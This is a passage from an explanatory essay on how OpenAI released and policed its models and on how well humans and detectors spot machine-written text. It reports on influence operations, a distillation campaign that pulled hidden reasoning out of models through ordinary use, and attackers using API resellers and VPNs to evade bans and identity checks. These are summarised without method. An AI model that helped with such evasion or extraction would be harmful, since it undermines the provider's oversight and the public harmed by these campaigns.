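OpenAI applied that test to its own models in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They reported that even this version did not reach "High", the risk level at which OpenAI requires extra safeguards, and that it added little to what other open-weight models could already do. OpenAI had also made this last argument for GPT-2.

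Both gpt-oss models are far more capable than GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had kept private for safety reasons. The tests covered catastrophic harm, not the harassment and spam that had worried OpenAI in 2020, and OpenAI cannot cut off a spammer who runs gpt-oss at home. The company may have decided that society can tolerate those harms, or that withholding one more model would no longer prevent them. Either way, it had stopped treating an API as the only responsible way to release a capable language model.

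### Influence operations and fraud in 2026

The influence operations that people feared in 2020 did happen. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Iranian group had placed almost 100 articles under invented names. The Russian group ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 for severity, the first it had disrupted at that level.

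The operators got around the ban on Russian users by hiding their location with VPNs, which route a connection through another country, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them produce campaign material with it. They did use it to forge leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). But much of what the organisation published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

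OpenAI could read those internal reports because the operators had used its service to write them. It learned far more from them than from its 2019 search of public forums, although people writing to a superior have reason to exaggerate their success. The ban itself probably did less damage, because it took away a writing aid and the operation could carry on with its employees, its fake organisation and another company's chatbot.

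In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts promoting a supposed Israeli think tank run from Russia, and the campaign seems to have reached few people, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The same month, OpenAI also banned accounts belonging to criminals in Poipet, Cambodia, who had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

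When a company sells access to a model through an API, only that company has the records of misuse, so outsiders have to take much of what OpenAI reports on trust. This matters most when OpenAI has a stake in the findings. In June it published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, about accounts probably run from China. One group had written social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it gains if the public learns that some of the complaints were fake. The finding may well be correct, and OpenAI did call the wider debate legitimate.

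### GPT-5.6 and the US government

By 2026 the US government was also helping decide who could use OpenAI's models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that the government had to approve each customer. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was taking part. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration lifted the restrictions after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July.

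The request was formally voluntary, but two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had used export controls to force OpenAI's rival Anthropic to withdraw two models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, regards the result as licensing in effect. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that the president could secretly favour some companies or customers. The administration had still not published its rules in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, that it was unclear even which models they covered.

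The staggered release worked only because OpenAI held the weights, which supports what it wrote in 2020 about widening access over time. Shevlane suggested that governments could set the rules for access. One did so in 2026, but without public rules there was no way to tell whether its judgement was better than OpenAI's. OpenAI argued that the arrangement should not become the default, partly because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

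### Copying, resale and open models

Customers can also use an API to copy some of what the provider is trying to protect. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' reasoning, the hidden record of how a model works through a task. The operators had manipulated the models through ordinary use, without breaking into any database. Another developer could have trained a model on the results, and OpenAI would have no control over that copy.

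Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combine "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" with widely available hacking software that was originally made for testing an organisation's own defences.

Resale lets attackers get around the provider's identity checks. The provider can still see the prompts and close the account, but it does not know who is writing them, and the reseller can open another account. Attackers' use of resellers suggests that the checks have some effect, unless they buy resold access because it is cheaper.

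The agency found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. OpenAI had worried in 2019 that GPT-2 would do the same for spam and propaganda. An API can keep misuse difficult only if no comparable model is available without one. McGuffie and Newhouse had already feared unsupervised copies more than GPT-3 itself, and by November 2026 attackers had capable models that no provider supervised.

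## Whether readers can tell machine-written text from human writing

Simonite asked in a July 2020 headline whether a person or a machine had written it, and the summary below described both GPT-3's progress and its limits. Dale found the same mix of admiration and reservation in the technology press that summer. The general press ran more alarming headlines, though the articles were usually calmer.

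Much of the excitement came from new users of the API's private beta who were posting their results. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* reported several of these in July 2020. Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist, had used GPT-3 to write stories, songs, press releases and technical manuals. The artist Mario Klingemann gave it a title, the word "It" and the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome, and got a story about Londoners' fondness for Twitter. The programmer John Carmack felt "a slight shiver" when he learned that it could more or less write code. Altman wrote that the hype was "way too much" and that GPT-3, though impressive, had serious weaknesses and sometimes made "very silly mistakes".

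### Choosing the best output

The posts mostly showed GPT-3 at its best. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. Dale noted that users often ran a prompt several times and shared the most convincing result.

Dale cites an estimate by Gwern Branwen that, with careful prompting, about one in five of GPT-3's fiction samples was worth showing, compared with one in a hundred for GPT-2. If a share p of samples is worth showing, the chance of getting at least one in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Branwen's estimated rates, eight attempts would produce at least one sample worth showing 83% of the time with GPT-3 and 8% of the time with GPT-2.

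The Guardian published a piece under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The newspaper had told GPT-3 to convince readers that robots come in peace, and its editors assembled the published text from the best parts of eight essays GPT-3 produced. They explained this in a note and compared the work to editing a human writer's opinion piece. Dale found the note disingenuous, because anyone who had looked through rejected GPT-3 outputs knew how bad they could be, and The Guardian had not published the originals.

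An essay put together this way is weak evidence of how often GPT-3 could fool a reader without human help. Selection matters less as an objection when the concern is misuse, because a propagandist can also discard bad drafts.

### OpenAI's experiment with news articles

OpenAI's researchers had already run a test without this kind of selection and reported it in the May 2020 paper on GPT-3. They took 25 titles and subtitles from the news site Newser and had models of several sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. The prompt contained three earlier news articles as examples. Software selected and formatted the outputs so that nobody could pick the best ones.

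About 80 people in the United States judged each model. They saw a real title and subtitle, followed by either the real article or the model's version, and chose one of five answers ranging from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know", so guessing would score 50%. To check that people were paying attention, they also tested a deliberately bad model that was small, had no examples to follow and chose its words more randomly.

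| Model that wrote the articles | Approximate length | Readers' accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 200 words | 86% | 83–90% |
| GPT-3, 125 million parameters | 200 words | 76% | 72–80% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 200 words | 62% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 200 words | 55% | 52–58% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 200 words | 52% | 49–54% |
| Deliberately bad model | 500 words | 88% | 84–91% |
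| GPT-3, 175 billion | 500 words | 52% | 48–57% |

The confidence interval for the full model includes 50%, so the result is compatible with guessing. People caught the bad model easily and spent more time on articles from the larger models, so carelessness does not explain the result. The researchers ran the 500-word test, with 12 Reuters stories, because earlier work had found that people detect machine text better when they see more of it, but the extra length did not improve detection.

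Readers did much worse on some articles than on others. Only 12% recognised GPT-3's story about a split in the United Methodist Church as machine-written. The easiest article to identify, about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's promise to keep wearing the same tuxedo, repeated itself, but accuracy was still only 61%.

The experiment did not test the literal question in WIRED's headline, because people had written all the titles and subtitles. GPT-3 wrote only the articles, so it started with a subject and an angle that a journalist had already chosen.

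An article that passed as human-written could still be inaccurate. GPT-3 had no information about the events beyond the title and subtitle, so it had to invent the details. The researchers listed factual errors among the clues that could show an article was machine-written, at least to readers who know the facts.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 1,054 participants rate news fragments on two separate scales, one from machine to human and the other from fake to legitimate. Human and machine text received nearly the same ratings on both. But the evidence is weaker than it would appear from the number of participants, because machines had written about 98% of the fragments. If the study's 2,318 judgements were spread in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference.

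### Practice and feedback

Almost nobody in May 2020 had read much text from a large language model, so OpenAI's experiment could not show how familiarity with such text affects readers' ability to recognize it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, using non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Each machine-written article had the same title and subtitle as a human-written one from an American publication.

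Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the machine-written articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones. That is barely better than chance, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five others, who often used the models for writing or editing, caught 93% on the same task and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human articles.

The researchers then gave the five experienced readers harder material. Some articles came from a different company's model, some had been paraphrased, and some came from o1-pro, an OpenAI model new to all five. For the last batch, the researchers compiled the readers' clues into a guidebook and told o1-pro to avoid everything in it. Across all 300 articles, 150 of them written by humans, the five readers' majority vote was wrong about one.

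The majority vote was much more reliable than some of the individual readers. One reader took o1-pro's contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, caught only 17% of its ordinary articles and missed every one from the guidebook batch. The others outvoted that reader because they looked instead for overused words such as "testament" and "crucial", predictable sentence patterns, quotations in which every expert sounded alike, and vague, optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers tended to suspect any unusual word or neutral tone, and they expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines, when the opposite is true.

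Russell and colleagues show that ordinary practice can make someone very good at recognizing machine-written text, but they don't show how many people have become that good. They found one outstanding reader in their first group, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. They paid all five, who were freelancers, to read closely and explain each decision, which few newspaper readers would do.

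Feedback also helps people recognize machine-written text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants who were told the right answer after each pair were correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who were not. The group given feedback became more accurate as the session went on, and the 65.1% average includes the early pairs, before they had learned much.

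Without feedback, people were least accurate when they were most confident, scoring below 50%. This seems to be partly because they assumed the more readable passage was the human one. They were far more accurate when it was, and this effect was smaller among people who received feedback. This matters for teachers, who may never find out whether an accusation against a student was right.

Earlier attempts at training had achieved less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being machine-written, cites research in which training raised accuracy on GPT-3's text only to about 55%. According to Milička and colleagues, participants in that research got a short lesson before the test. The Czech participants could instead test their own ideas on one pair after another.

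In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people are generally unreliable at recognising AI-generated content, and that text is harder to recognise than images or voices. Only two of the 24 estimates for text were statistically above 50%. One came from a study of Hungarian stories, whose readers were right 66% of the time. The other came from an experiment in which people chatted with a partner and were right 85% of the time if they knew it might be a chatbot, but 52% if they did not. The experiment had only 21 participants, but it suggests that tests may overstate detection in daily life, where nobody tells readers to look for a machine.

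Ramos's count can easily miss skilled readers. He calculated the statistical uncertainty from the number of readers in each study, regardless of how many texts they judged, so a very small panel could hardly ever score clearly above chance. Two people who assessed application statements for a physical therapy course identified the machine-written ones with 97% and 99% accuracy, but Ramos did not count even their result as clearly above chance. The review also screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results, and it does not include the study of experienced ChatGPT users. Its conclusion is sound for average readers without training, the kind OpenAI also tested in 2020.

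### What software can detect

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a model wrote a text. The best detectors are now far better at this than most readers. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues compared Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, with general-purpose models that they simply asked to judge the texts. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Among 9,687 human documents in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

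Chatbots used to be poor at telling whether a person or a machine had written a text. On a smaller set of documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 55% accuracy at this, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in November 2026. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a story that later won a prize. Desai and colleagues think Granta tried this only a few months too early. The story's author was cleared of misconduct.

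Text that a person wrote and a model then edited is harder to classify, partly because people disagree about what to call it. In the tests that Desai and colleagues used, any text that has passed through a model counts as AI prose, even if the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only once the editing passes a threshold, so the researchers did not score it on this kind of text. One of them works for Pangram's maker, but the general-purpose models' results support the same conclusion.

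### Machine-written text in newspapers and on the web

These detectors can be used to estimate how much machine-written text people now come across. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier version of Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. It flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as fully AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

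The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather reports had the highest share, at about 28%. In the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces that summer but only 0.7% of other articles. Most of the flagged opinion writers were outside contributors, including politicians and executives.

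The researchers checked 200 flagged articles from different newspapers and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. They also checked facts in 200 other articles. Of the 100 that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, 41 contained at least one made-up claim, such as a false quotation or statistic, compared with five of the 100 it had labelled human. GPT-3 had also invented details in the 2020 experiment.

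An inexperienced reader could not make up for the missing disclosure. If 9.1% of articles involve AI and readers perform as they did in the study of ChatGPT users, an inexperienced reader who suspects an article of involving AI would be right about 10% of the time, hardly more often than by picking articles at random. A single experienced reader would be right about 70% of the time.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study published in August, sampled 490,000 English-language web pages from a public archive covering January 2021 to July 2026. A free version of the AI detector Pangram flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 sample as showing significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published since ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, the share was 35%. AI writing was much more common on commercial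 sites than on university or government sites, where Pangram flagged about 1% of pages in 2026.

The 35% is based on far fewer pages than the 10%. According to Pew Research Center's methodology for the study, only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable publication date, so at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages in the July sample could be used to calculate the 35%. Dated pages may also differ from the rest, since news sites and blogs are more likely to date what they publish. However, Pew cites separate research using the Internet Archive that also found 35% for newly published websites.

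### How detector errors change the estimates

A detector can flag human writing by mistake (a false positive) or miss machine writing (a false negative). False positives raise the published share of machine-written texts, and false negatives lower it. If a detector catches a share s of machine-written texts, wrongly flags a share f of human ones, and flags a share q of all texts, the true share of machine-written texts is (q − f) / (s − f).

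Text from before ChatGPT can be used to estimate f, since nearly everything flagged there is a mistake. In the newspaper study, Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, or 0.1%. The free version that Pew used flagged about 1% of web pages from 2021 and 2022. The share of machine-written text that each detector missed is harder to estimate, so the last column below uses one in five, only as an illustration.

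| Sample | Share flagged | Estimate if the detector missed nothing | Estimate if it missed 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| All web pages, July 2026 | 10% | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| Dated web pages since ChatGPT | 35% | 34.3% | 43.0% |

False positives therefore change the totals very little, although each one could lead to a writer being unfairly accused. Machine-written text that the detectors miss could affect the totals more. In May 2026 Pangram acknowledged that its detector had labelled some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released an update. Pew used a different, free model, which may have made the same mistake on recent pages. The newspaper study ended before those models came out, but its older detector could have missed other machine-written text.

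Comparisons between detectors are less reassuring than the low false-positive rates. Russell and colleagues ran a rival product, GPTZero, on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated, and it labeled 22% of them differently. They attribute this mainly to how the two products treat mixed text. Pew Research Center checked the free detector it used against Pangram's commercial one, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. But most pages are human-written, so two detectors would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which allows for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. Both detectors also come from Pangram, so they may make the same mistakes.

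The 35% also depends on the threshold Pew chose. Pew's detector gives each page a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and Pew counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. The 35% therefore includes pages that a person wrote and a model edited. The 3.9% of newspaper articles that Pangram labelled as mixed also include such texts. Neither study shows how much of the work the person did.

Pew also found evidence of the trend without relying on a detector. On pages published since ChatGPT's launch, em dashes were about twice as common in 2026 as in early 2023, and the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction was nearly three times as common. People may have picked up some of these habits from AI, so the counts support the rise in AI writing but don't confirm its exact size.
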